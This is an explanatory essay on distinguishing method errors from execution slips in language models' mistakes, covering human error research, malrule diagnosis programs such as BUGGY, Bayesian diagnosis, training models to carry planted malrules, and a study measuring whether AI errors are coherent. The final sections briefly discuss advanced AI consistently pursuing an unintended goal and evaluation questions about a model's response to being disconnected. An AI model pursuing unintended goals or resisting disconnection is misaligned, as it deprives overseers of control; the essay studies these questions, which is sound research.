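# Teaching AI models to tell method errors from execution slips in their own mistakes

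## What separates a method error from an execution slip

A method error is a failure caused by a flawed general procedure, which would give a wrong answer even if carried out perfectly. An execution slip is a failure in carrying out a sound procedure. People make both, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It matters whether a model can tell which one caused its failure, because the two need different remedies.

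Two pupils are subtracting 38 from 52. The correct answer is 14. The first pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger, so she gets 8 − 2 = 6 in the units and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens, and writes 26. The second borrows correctly, which gives him 12 − 8 in the units and 4 − 3 in the tens, but he misremembers 12 − 8 as 5 and writes 15.

The second pupil should do the sum again, and perhaps practise his number facts. This won't help the first pupil, who needs to learn borrowing. She will get 26 again, and if she goes over her working, she will find that every step follows her rule. If she adds 26 to 38, she will get 64 and can see that something is wrong, but not what. Her rule gives the right answer when no column needs a borrow, as in 57 − 32, so a worksheet of such sums would not reveal the problem.

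*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), a study of where children's faulty procedures come from, lists her rule as "smaller from larger". Such rules are common. For *Errors in Children's Subtraction* (1981), Young and O'Shea wrote a small program of condition-and-action rules that subtracts correctly, then damaged it by removing rules or adding rules from other kinds of arithmetic. The damaged versions accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, excluding those in number facts, that ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 problems. The lecture notes *Production system model of skill-correction* summarize Young and O'Shea's account as the child "faithfully following wrong algorithms", whereas the standard view in education had blamed poor recall, tiredness and carelessness.

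### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The distinction comes from the psychology of human error and rests on intention. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. Someone who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King". A driver who means to stop at the fish store takes the usual road home instead. Norman traced slips to three sources: an intention that is too vague or based on a misread situation, a habit or association that becomes active when it should not or fades when it is needed, and an action that is triggered at the wrong moment. He left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems.

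In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason classifies failures by whether the person intended to act and whether the actions went as planned. If the person did not intend to act at all, the failure was an involuntary movement and not an error. If they intended to act but the actions did not go as planned, it was a slip (a failure of execution) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was probably inadequate, and Reason calls the error a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient has made a mistake, even if the arithmetic is careful. Medicine has since adopted the division as "error of execution" and "error of planning", according to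 *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a comparison of medical definitions.

Intention also explains why people catch some errors and miss others. Norman argued that to catch a slip, a person needs some monitoring process that detects a discrepancy between what they intended and what they did. A mistake produces no such discrepancy, because the person does what they meant to do, as the pupil who wrote 26 did.

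Nobody can check a language model's intention, if it has one, so the test for models has to be whether the procedure the model actually followed was sound and whether the model carried it out correctly. This shifts the boundary between the two kinds of error slightly. In Reason's terms, a person who knows how to borrow when subtracting but absent-mindedly fails to do so has had a lapse. But a model that subtracts the smaller digit from the larger on one attempt has followed a wrong procedure on that attempt, which counts as a method error even if the model borrows correctly on every other attempt.

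### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine the probability of each possible next token, and the system usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get the answer 14 on one run and 15 on the next. Running the model again on the same input is called resampling. If each run is independent and has a chance *a* of being right, the chance that at least one of *K* runs is right is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*K*. This chance is 94 percent for eight runs when *a* is 0.3, but it stays at zero for any number of runs when *a* is zero.

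Many models now write out their reasoning before the final answer. A reader can inspect this text like a pupil's working, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes after a model has learned to predict text. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A grader that looks only at the final answer gives 26 and 15 the same score, so the score doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

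An agent is a model that works in steps, taking an action such as a web search, reading the result and then choosing the next action. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model explained in free text why each faulty stretch of an agent's run was wrong, and the researchers extracted 4,631 short reasons from such explanations. The explanations describe problems such as misread constraints, calculation errors, unverified evidence and premature commitment to an answer. Several of these could be either method errors or execution slips. For example, an agent that relied on unverified evidence may have no habit of checking its sources, or it may usually check them and have skipped one.

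### Level and recurrence

People commonly assume that method errors, unlike slips, recur. *The Significance of Learner's Errors* (Corder, 1967) built that assumption into the study of second-language learning by dividing learners' failures into unsystematic ones, due to tiredness or a lapse of memory, and systematic ones, which reveal what the learner currently thinks the rules of the language are. Corder called the unsystematic ones "mistakes", though they are close to what Reason calls slips. He also admitted that the problem of telling the two kinds apart "is one of some difficulty".

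The assumption joins two separate questions: whether the procedure or its execution failed, and whether the error tends to recur when someone tries the same or a similar problem again. Reason's own evidence shows that execution errors can recur. He calls it a myth that errors are random, and he points to British studies of trains passing signals at danger, in which a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases. A driver who passes a red signal in error usually knows the rule about red signals, so the failure is usually one of execution, yet it keeps happening at the same places.

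For language models the two questions give four combinations.

| | Recurring | One-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Method error** | The model uses the formula for a circle's area whenever a question asks for the circumference. Replace the procedure. | The model picks the area formula on one attempt in ten and the right formula on the rest. Run it again and compare. |
| **Execution error** | The model sets up a calculation correctly but gets very large products wrong every time. Give the multiplication to a calculator. | The model sets up 3 × 7 correctly and writes 22. Run it again, or check that line. |

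The circle and the 22 come from a table of error categories in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), but the frequencies here are invented for illustration. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read wrong responses from another model and labeled each with its most critical mistake. Such a label can at best identify the level of the mistake, because one response cannot show whether the model would use the area formula again.

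Accuracy on the first try does not show it either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of arithmetic problems. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once in repeated attempts. One model's errors were spread thinly over many problems, in other words, while another's sat on the same problems again and again. (Statisticians will see a likeness to variance and bias.)

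Recurring execution errors are the least intuitive of the four, but arithmetic provides good evidence of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested algebraic reasoning and found that frontier models stayed above 50 percent accuracy on multiplication up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits and every model failed at fifteen. The models could handle large numbers in addition. Multiplication is harder because the number of partial products grows with the square of the number of digits.

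Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found two kinds of error in the same task, one recurring and one apparently one-off. They asked models, most of them from 2025, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. The two kinds of error explained 92.4 percent of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 percent of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 percent of those of GPT-5. The recurring error is misalignment, in which the answer fits a sum with one number shifted sideways by a few places. GPT-5, which mostly made this error, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, and its software cuts long numbers into three-digit tokens. The likely cause is therefore a fixed property of the input, and the error should return whenever that property does.

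The other kind is the close carry error, in which the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. These errors seem to occur independently and at random. If the model gets each such column wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the data largely fit that formula. For example, with a 2 percent error rate and ten such columns, about 82 percent of sums would be correct. Bie and colleagues varied the sums instead of repeating one sum many times, so we can only infer that a second run would usually correct a given carry error.

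A calculator removes most errors of both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, without being taught a new way to add, because it usually computed the sum with a short script. The remaining errors came from failing to use the tool or from copying its result wrongly.

The digits that models get wrong can follow a pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, ran small models on 16,991 multiplication problems and found that in some Qwen models, errors in the low-order columns mostly kept the right parity, with one even digit replacing another, for example. In the higher columns, more of the errors were carries that were off by one. A pattern in the wrong answers is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of a faulty method.

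Whether a mistake is a method error or an execution error also depends on which procedure one has in mind, so "execution error" means little unless one names the procedure. If a model correctly decides to multiply a price by a quantity but gets the product wrong, it has made an execution error relative to its plan for the word problem. But the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites research in which models multiplied by superficial pattern-matching and had particular trouble with the middle digits. If so, the model's way of multiplying is itself faulty, and the same failure is also a method error relative to the multiplication.

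### Diagnosis, scope and checking

The first of the three abilities needed to learn from a failure is diagnosis, which means determining whether the method or its execution went wrong and whether the error will recur. Naming the error's category is only the first step in diagnosing it. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the observed failure, the category a researcher assigned to it, the underlying failure mode (which nobody observes directly), and the remedy. One remedy often addresses several categories, as a code interpreter does, so a long list of categories may require only a few remedies.

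The second ability is to apply the fix at the right scope. A lesson about borrowing should change the first pupil's answers to 52 − 38 and every other subtraction that needs a borrow, but not the answer to 57 − 32. Some children apply the lesson too widely and borrow in every column, which gives 115 for 57 − 32. Brown and VanLehn report Young and O'Shea's suggestion that a child might learn this from a run of examples that all required borrowing. A lesson can also be too narrow, as when a pupil memorises that 52 − 38 is 14 but still writes 57 for 81 − 38.

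The third is to give a diagnosis that other people can check. "I take the smaller digit from the larger" is a malrule, a wrong procedure precise enough to predict wrong answers. It predicts that the pupil will answer 57 to 81 − 38, so if she writes the correct answer, 43, that counts against the diagnosis. "I was careless" is hard to check this way because it fits almost any wrong answer.

Developers want these abilities because the wrong remedy costs money and can do damage. Resampling a recurring method error repeatedly produces the same wrong answer, and retraining a model over a single slip risks disrupting a procedure that worked. Bie and colleagues doubt that correcting deficiencies by hand, one at a time, can ever produce a reliable general-purpose system. A model that diagnosed its own failures could take over part of that work.

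Overseers, meaning the auditors, regulators and safety staff who judge whether a system is fit for use, care about the distinction because it affects which failures they should expect. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, says that Norman's and Reason's division is appealing because it is useful in root cause analysis, the search for what lies behind an incident. After a one-off slip, an overseer can expect a certain rate of failure and add checks. A recurring method error means that the system will fail on a whole class of cases, possibly in every copy at once, and that a test set without those cases won't reveal the problem. The finished work may not show which kind of error occurred. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) warns that planning errors probably leave few traces in the final spreadsheet. An overseer who sees only a model's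 answers has much the same problem, and has to rely on further tests or on the model's own account of what went wrong.

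## Inferring a faulty procedure from a pattern of wrong answers

An overseer can infer a good deal about a procedure from its answers alone, given enough answers to the right problems. Researchers developed ways to do this for pupils' arithmetic in the 1970s and 1980s, and recent studies of language models use their methods.

### A library of faulty steps

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic errors were random. He added 27,493 and 1,509 and got 28,991. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 he should have carried instead of the other digit. When a word problem called for adding 2,975 and 1,828, he set up the sum correctly and wrote 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems too. He made the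 same error with carries when he multiplied.

The program BUGGY, best known from a 1978 paper by Brown and Burton, could represent such a pupil. It stored a skill as a network of sub-procedures. For subtraction, these include setting out the problem, working through the columns, borrowing, borrowing from a zero and looking up the difference between two digits. Larger procedures can share a sub-procedure, so one faulty way of carrying can cause errors in both addition and multiplication. Along with the correct version of each sub-procedure, the researchers stored an average of two or three faulty ones. To imitate a pupil, BUGGY replaced a correct version with a faulty one and ran the whole network. To diagnose a pupil, it ran the network with different faulty versions on the problems the pupil had done, and kept the versions that produced the same answers.

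This is a demanding standard, because a malrule has to predict both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits she will write. Brown and VanLehn said that a pupil had a malrule only if it accounted for her answers to an entire test. But pupils with a malrule also make slips, such as writing 3 for 9 − 5. *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987), a review of programs that diagnose students, explains that BUGGY therefore searched for a diagnosis that needed as few slips as possible. It counted any error that the best malrule left unexplained as a slip. If the library lacks the malrule that a pupil is really using, the program will try to fit her answers with some combination of others and may get the diagnosis completely wrong.

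Pupils often have several malrules, and one can hide another. In one of VanLehn's examples, a pupil writes 0 in any column with a 0 on top, and elsewhere takes the smaller digit from the larger. On 712 − 56 she doesn't borrow from the 1, so the tens column never becomes 0 − 5 and her rule about zeros doesn't apply. She writes 744, the same answer she would give without that rule.

BUGGY handled pairs of malrules by brute force. It had 55 malrules, which make about 3,025 pairs, and it computed in advance the answers each pair would produce on a fixed test. Burton's hand analysis found pupils with four malrules at once, and covering those would have taken about 9 million combinations. His later program, DEBUGGY, built combinations gradually. It began with perhaps ten malrules that explained some of the pupil's answers, paired them with each other and with malrules that are easily hidden, kept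 the best-fitting pairs, and repeated this until the fit stopped improving.

DEBUGGY's library of 104 malrules came from hand analysis of several thousand subtraction tests. A few of these malrules account for many of the errors. Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989) list the eleven most common in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*. The first, "smaller from larger", has a count of 124, the second has 67, and the last has 12.

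Even so, such programs, including BUGGY, could not diagnose about 50 percent of children, according to Orey and Burton (1992) in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*. Some of these children may have had a malrule that was missing from the library, and others may have changed malrules partway through the test, so the figure does not mean that half of the children made only slips. Four decades after BUGGY, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, still described the task as challenging because pupils can vary a procedure in so many ways.

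### Choosing problems that separate the explanations

The next table gives the answers that five malrules from this literature produce on three subtraction problems.

| Procedure | 57 − 32 | 50 − 38 | 52 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 25 | 12 | 14 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| If the top digit is 0, copy the bottom digit | 25 | 28 | 14 |
| If a column needs a borrow, write 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
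| If the top digit is 0, write 0 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| Borrow, but don't reduce the next digit | 25 | 22 | 24 |

A pupil with any of these malrules gets 57 − 32 right. The other two are trigger problems, problems on which a given malrule and the correct method give different answers. 50 − 38 is a trigger problem for all five malrules, but some of them give the same wrong answer. A pupil who writes 28 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger or copying the bottom digit under a zero. Langley and colleagues count 124 cases of the first and 40 of the second, which suggests odds of about three to one. Asking her for 52 − 38 will usually settle it, because taking the smaller digit from the larger gives 26, while the other malrule gives the correct answer, 14.

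An exact match with a malrule does not rule out a slip either. A pupil who knows how to borrow but once forgets to reduce the 5 in 50 − 38 will write 22, the same answer the last malrule in the table gives, but she should get the next problem of this kind right.

Longer problems produce more distinct wrong answers, which helps identify the fault, but one problem is still not enough. Brown and colleagues list about two dozen wrong answers to 15,300 − 9,522, each of which can result from a simple fault in the network. They also point out that different faults can lead to the same answer, and that a pupil with many misconceptions can still get a particular problem right.

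People tend to choose poor test problems. Brown and colleagues turned BUGGY into a game in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and tried to identify its malrule. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5, tried two more short sums with carries, and declared the case solved. They thought the pupil added the carried 1 to the units digit instead of the tens. That fits 17 + 5, where the units add to 12, the carried 1 turns the 2 into a 3, and the tens digit stays 1. But on 21 + 39 their theory gives 51, and the pupil answered 15. It answered 21 to 51 + 1,707. Adding up all the digits in the problem gives both of these answers, and it also gives 13 for 17 + 5. The team's first sums all resembled the original example, so they could not show that the theory was wrong.

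To prove their diagnosis in the game, the teachers had to predict the pupil's answers to five new problems, not just describe the malrule. The program tried to include three problems where the malrule would produce a wrong answer and two where it would produce the right one. A teacher who expected every answer to be wrong would therefore fail, as would one whose theory was too narrow.

Burton also built IDEBUGGY, an interactive version of DEBUGGY that chose the problems itself. It kept a list of the diagnoses that fitted the pupil's answers so far and looked for a problem on which each would lead to a different answer. According to VanLehn, this could diagnose pupils very accurately with far fewer problems than a fixed test, although they sometimes had to wait too long for the computer to find the next problem.

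### How much each answer is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to calculate how far one answer should change a diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of a class has a certain malrule. On a trigger problem, a pupil with the malrule gives a wrong answer 95 percent of the time, and a pupil without it gives one 10 percent of the time. If a pupil gets one trigger problem wrong, the probability that she has the malrule is

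(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.285 / 0.355 ≈ 0.80.

So about one in five of the pupils who get that problem wrong do not have the malrule, and a teacher who retaught the method to all of them would be wasting their time. Now give the pupil a second, new trigger problem. If she gets it wrong too, the probability becomes

(0.803 × 0.95) / (0.803 × 0.95 + 0.197 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97.

If she gets it right, it becomes

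(0.803 × 0.05) / (0.803 × 0.05 + 0.197 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

With these figures, a correct answer shifts the estimate more than a wrong one, because it divides the odds that a pupil has the malrule by 18, while a wrong answer multiplies them by 9.5. On a problem such as 57 − 32, where the malrule gives the right answer, pupils with and without it should make mistakes about equally often, so neither a right nor a wrong answer changes the odds much.

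The exact digits of a wrong answer are more informative than the fact that it is wrong. Suppose that the malrule's errors always take the predicted form, and that only one slip in ten would produce the same number. A single match then multiplies the odds of the malrule by 95, raising its probability from 30 percent to about 98. The calculation overstates this probability because it leaves out rival malrules that predict the same number.

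The calculation also assumes that a pupil without the malrule who slips on one problem is no more likely to slip on the next. A pupil who misremembers 12 − 8 as 5 will get both 52 − 38 and 62 − 48 wrong every time. A tester who set him those problems would grow confident that he could not borrow, when he had only misremembered one number fact. A language model that always gets a particular large product wrong poses the same risk. The second problem should therefore test the suspected malrule but otherwise share as little as possible with the first.

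Educational testing has long used the same two error rates, called slip and guess. The slip rate is the probability that a student who has mastered a skill answers wrongly, and the guess rate is the probability that a student who has not mastered it answers correctly. If having the malrule counts as not having mastered the skill, the example above has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.05.

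Knowledge tracing, which tutoring programs use to estimate mastery from a student's past answers, makes the same update after each answer. Its standard Bayesian form then adds a chance that the student has just learned the skill. If that chance is 10 percent, this raises the probability of mastery after one wrong answer from about 20 to about 28 percent. The learning term drops out for a language model if its weights stay fixed and it cannot see its earlier attempts.

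The DINA model (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") extends the idea to problems that require several skills. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = (1 − *s*)^*η* × *g*^(1 − *η*),

where *s* is the slip rate and *g* the guess rate for that problem, and *η* is 1 if the student has every skill the problem requires and 0 otherwise. A student who lacks one skill has the same chance as a student who lacks three, so a test needs problems that require different sets of skills to show which one is missing.

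Neither model identifies a malrule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* that methods such as knowledge tracing track whether students answer correctly, "not why they answer incorrectly". In these models, a slip is any failure by a student who has the skill, and a student without the skill has a low chance of success. The models discard the digits of wrong answers, which BUGGY treated as its main evidence.

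### Procedures that break down and get patched

Unlike the pupils described so far, real pupils often don't keep a malrule from one problem to the next. Brown and VanLehn's Repair Theory offers an explanation. A pupil who has not learned to borrow starts on 52 − 38 and reaches 2 − 8. She believes she has to subtract, but she knows she can't take 8 from 2. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A computer program would stop, but a pupil taking a test usually improvises a way to continue, which they call a repair.

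One gap in a student's knowledge can lead to four different malrules. A student who doesn't know how to take 8 from 2 can leave the column blank and move on, or abandon the problem. She can swap the two digits and take 2 from 8, which is the malrule "smaller from larger". Or she can reason that someone who has two apples and loses eight has none left, and write 0.

To generate malrules systematically, Brown and VanLehn removed one rule at a time from a correct procedure and applied every repair to every impasse that followed. They added "critics", which reject a repair if its result looks wrong, such as one that leaves a blank in the middle of the answer. The theory produced 33 procedures. Pupils were already known to use 21 of them, one was correct, and one was so absurd that the researchers thought no pupil would use it. The remaining ten were predictions. Sixteen of the 33 were known when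 the researchers first tested the theory in September 1979, and several more turned up in pupils' work over the next three months.

That is good evidence for the theory, but it covered only 21 of the 89 malrules on record. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number to 43 by letting impasses arise under nine further conditions. They left those conditions out of the theory because they had chosen them to fit the data.

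Brown and VanLehn therefore concluded that a malrule "may be systematic and yet not stable", which matters for diagnosis. A pupil who remembers her repair for months will show the same malrule each time. If she remembers it only until the end of the test, she may show one malrule on Monday and a different one later in the week, which they call bug migration. If she improvises a new repair at each impasse, her errors will vary within a single test. They call this tinkering, and DEBUGGY could not diagnose it because no single malrule fitted all the answers.

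Their evidence for this was informal in 1980. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, gives a clearer case, one pupil's complete test with three repairs to the same impasse. He proposes that the impasse arises because textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems only. In 65 − 19, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, and the pupil remembers both descriptions. In 365 − 109, no column fits both, so she gets stuck. If she keeps "next to the left", she gets 256, which is correct. If she keeps "leftmost", she takes the 1 from the 3 and gets 166. If she doesn't take it from anywhere, she gets 266. VanLehn's pupil made all three choices in one sitting, along with some ordinary slips.

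According to VanLehn, this pupil follows a stable but incomplete procedure that breaks down at the same point every time. She gets some borrowing problems right and others wrong in different ways, and she might well give other answers if she took the test again. Each of her wrong repairs is a method error, though no particular wrong answer need recur. She looks careless only on the usual assumption that slips vary and method errors repeat. She needs to be taught where to borrow from, and telling her to take more care would not help.

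A tester looking for such a gap should therefore check whether the errors fall on the same kind of problem, even if the answers differ. As the example shows, a gap can come from the practice problems. None of the textbook's problems distinguished "next to the left" from "leftmost", so practice on them could not have taught her which was right.

### What the pupil was trying to do

It is usually safe to assume which correct method a pupil was attempting in school subtraction, but often not in programming, where there may be several good ways to write the same program. In *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business*, Johnson, Draper and Soloway (1983) studied 204 beginners' Pascal programs and concluded that nobody can identify a bug without knowing what the programmer intended.

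In their simplified example, a program should average daily rainfall figures, reject negative numbers and stop when the user types 99999. If the user types a negative number and then 99999, a student's program counts the 99999 as rainfall. If the student meant to check each number once and skip the bad ones, the program has three bugs: a WHILE that should be an IF, an unnecessary instruction to read a number, and a missing ELSE. But if the student meant to keep asking until the user typed an acceptable number, there is only one bug, a missing check for 99999 before adding the number to the total.

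The choice of reading affects whether the error is in the plan or the code, as well as the number of bugs. If there are three bugs, the plan was sound and the student coded it badly. On the other reading, the student may never have considered that someone might type 99999 straight after a bad number, which would be a fault in the plan.

Johnson and colleagues preferred the second reading because the program as a whole closely follows the plan of asking again until a number is acceptable. That reading also gives fewer bugs, but they did not base their choice on the count, since one can count the bugs only after deciding which plan the student had in mind. The choice was harder for two slight variations of the program, because both plans gave the same number of bugs and the bugs were about equally plausible. In one variation, it helped somewhat that the student had used WHILE correctly elsewhere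 and so probably understood it. In the other, the remaining evidence did not clearly favor either plan. Interviewing the programmer would help, but that is hard to do with a class of 200.

A language model is easier to interview, but its reply may not describe how it produced the answer. One can also give it a new task on which the two plans lead to visibly different programs. This applies the idea of a trigger problem to intentions.

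### Malrules and language models

Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) applied the BUGGY approach to language models in *MALRULELIB*. They took 101 malrules from 67 papers on mathematics education and wrote each one as a runnable program, together with the correct procedure. The library's 498 templates can generate more than a million problems. The library restricts the numbers in each problem so that the malrule applies. In a subtraction problem about borrowing, for instance, it chooses digits that force a borrow in the intended column.

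The main test shows a model one mistake and asks what the same pupil would answer to a different problem. For example, a pupil evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 because she treats the root of a sum as the sum of the roots. The model must then predict how far from home she will say she is after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The correct straight-line distance is about 8.54 blocks, but the same faulty method gives 11. Later sections report how well models do at the easier task of naming the type of mistake.

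Nine models with between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters averaged 66 percent accuracy when solving problems themselves and 40 percent when predicting the pupil's answer to a problem in a new form. Changing the form of the problem lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points. Showing the models the pupil's working as well as the answer raised it by 3 to 15 points. That fits the older research, because a line of working such as √x² + √25 = x + 5 shows where the wrong rule came in, which a reader could only guess from the answer 13.

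The 40 percent figure may understate the models' ability to infer malrules. Chen and colleagues also gave models a description of the malrule and asked them only to apply it. The results for three of the larger models, rounded to whole percentages, were as follows.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-80B-Think | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Predict the pupil's answer from one mistake | 35% | 56% | 57% |
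| Predict it from a description of the malrule | 40% | 54% | 49% |

Two of the three models did worse with a description of the malrule than with an example. If inferring the malrule were the main difficulty, the description should have helped much more. Much of the difficulty seems to be in carrying out a procedure that the model would not normally use, so some of the wrong predictions may be execution errors in following a malrule that the model had correctly identified.

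One example may also be too little evidence for anyone to identify the faulty procedure. In the library, a pupil who adds before subtracting answers −11 to 29 − 28 + 12. A pupil who works from right to left would give the same answer, and the two would also match on the library's companion problem, in which a temperature of 45°F falls by 5 degrees and then rises by 3. Their answers would differ on 10 − 4 − 3, where working from right to left gives 9. A better test of diagnosis would let the model choose the next problem, as IDEBUGGY did. These models are also well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

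Liu and colleagues instead trained models to have malrules. They used three small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and 20 malrules for solving linear equations. One of these multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2*x* + 5) becomes 6*x* + 5. A model counted as having acquired a malrule if it reproduced the malrule at least 90 percent of the time on the types of equation where it applies and stayed above 90 percent accuracy on the others.

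Models trained on a single malrule failed the second requirement. They applied it to equations where it did not belong and became worse at solving those equations correctly. Mixing in correct solutions fixed this, even when only 25 percent of the training data was correct solutions. The models probably overapplied the malrule because examples of it alone do not show where it stops applying. Models trained on ten malrules together learned all of them and could still solve equations correctly when asked to, even without correct solutions in the training data. However, 5 to 80 examples of each malrule, about what one classroom could supply, were too few to train them.

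The training examples also had to show the working. Models trained only on wrong final answers acquired no malrules, however many examples they saw. The finding comes from small models and computer-generated algebra, so it may not hold for larger models or other subjects. Still, a developer who wants to plant a known malrule in a model, to test whether the model can diagnose it, should train on worked solutions.

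## Repeated sampling and the choice of remedy

A language model that can't see its earlier attempts can attempt the same problem a hundred times, whereas a teacher checking a diagnosis needs a new problem each time because the pupil remembers the last one. Resampling takes little effort and can quickly rule out some remedies, but it measures only whether an error recurs, not whether the method or its execution failed.

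### Bias and variance

When a model keeps missing in the same way, statisticians speak of bias, and when its answers scatter, of variance. For numerical answers, the average squared error over many runs splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers.

The first part is the squared bias. On 52 − 38, a model that always answers 26 has a squared bias of (26 − 14)² = 144 and no variance. A model that answers 12 on half its runs and 16 on the other half averages 14, so it has no bias, and its variance is 4.

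A model might subtract the smaller digit from the larger on half its runs and borrow correctly on the rest. Its average answer is then 20, and its mean squared error of 72 is the sum of a squared bias of 36 and a variance of 36. Half of its error counts as variance, even though its only fault is a wrong method.

Nobody can average the options B and D, so multiple-choice questions need another version of the formula. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, combine a model's answers to a question into one typical distribution over the options. The bias term is the distance between the correct answer and this typical distribution. The variance term is the average distance between the typical distribution and the individual runs. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the typical distribution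 is a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1.) They then define

error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

with both totals taken over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors are entirely inconsistent.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI will tend to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

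They generally took at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the variance on these benchmarks therefore comes from changes to the prompt, and resampling with a fixed prompt would not capture it.

Their most robust finding is that errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had markedly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Raising the reasoning budget through the models' settings had a much smaller effect, and it lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

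The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function, and the larger ones reduced bias faster than variance. The paper's abstract emphasizes the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but in a revised summary Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent".

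The revision followed public criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the ratio has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with almost no bias and very small variance would score close to 1, even if it was highly capable and rarely failed. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied in the post's discussion that such a model would still be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from run to run. He agreed that the blog post announcing the study had been sloppy, and the team changed it to say explicitly that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance.

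A more damaging objection is that the ratio depends on how often a model is wrong, as well as on how much its answers vary. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) shows that when each run picks a single option, the ratio is roughly the number of runs that depart from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. A model that is right on eight runs out of nine therefore scores 1/1, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer on eight runs and the right answer on the ninth scores 1/8, even though both depart from their most common answer equally often.

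The ratio can therefore rise just because a model gets better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets 50 of them wrong in the same way on every run, and slips on each of the other 50 in two runs out of ten. Slips make up 100 of its 600 errors, so it scores about 0.17. A larger model always gets 10 of the questions wrong, always gets 40 right, and slips on each of the remaining 50 in one run out of ten. Slips make up 50 of its 150 errors, so it scores about 0.33. The larger model looks twice as incoherent by this measure, even though it slips half as often.

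Graham and colleagues then used the same kind of data to measure inconsistency in four other ways, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model gets wrong a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. So the evidence that larger models make less consistent errors on hard questions is weak.

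This objection probably doesn't explain the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, which should have pushed the ratio down, but it went up. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests instead that, for many questions, a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and not from the models. Either way, the correlation is useful for choosing a remedy because it suggests that resampling helps more after a long failed run than after a short one.

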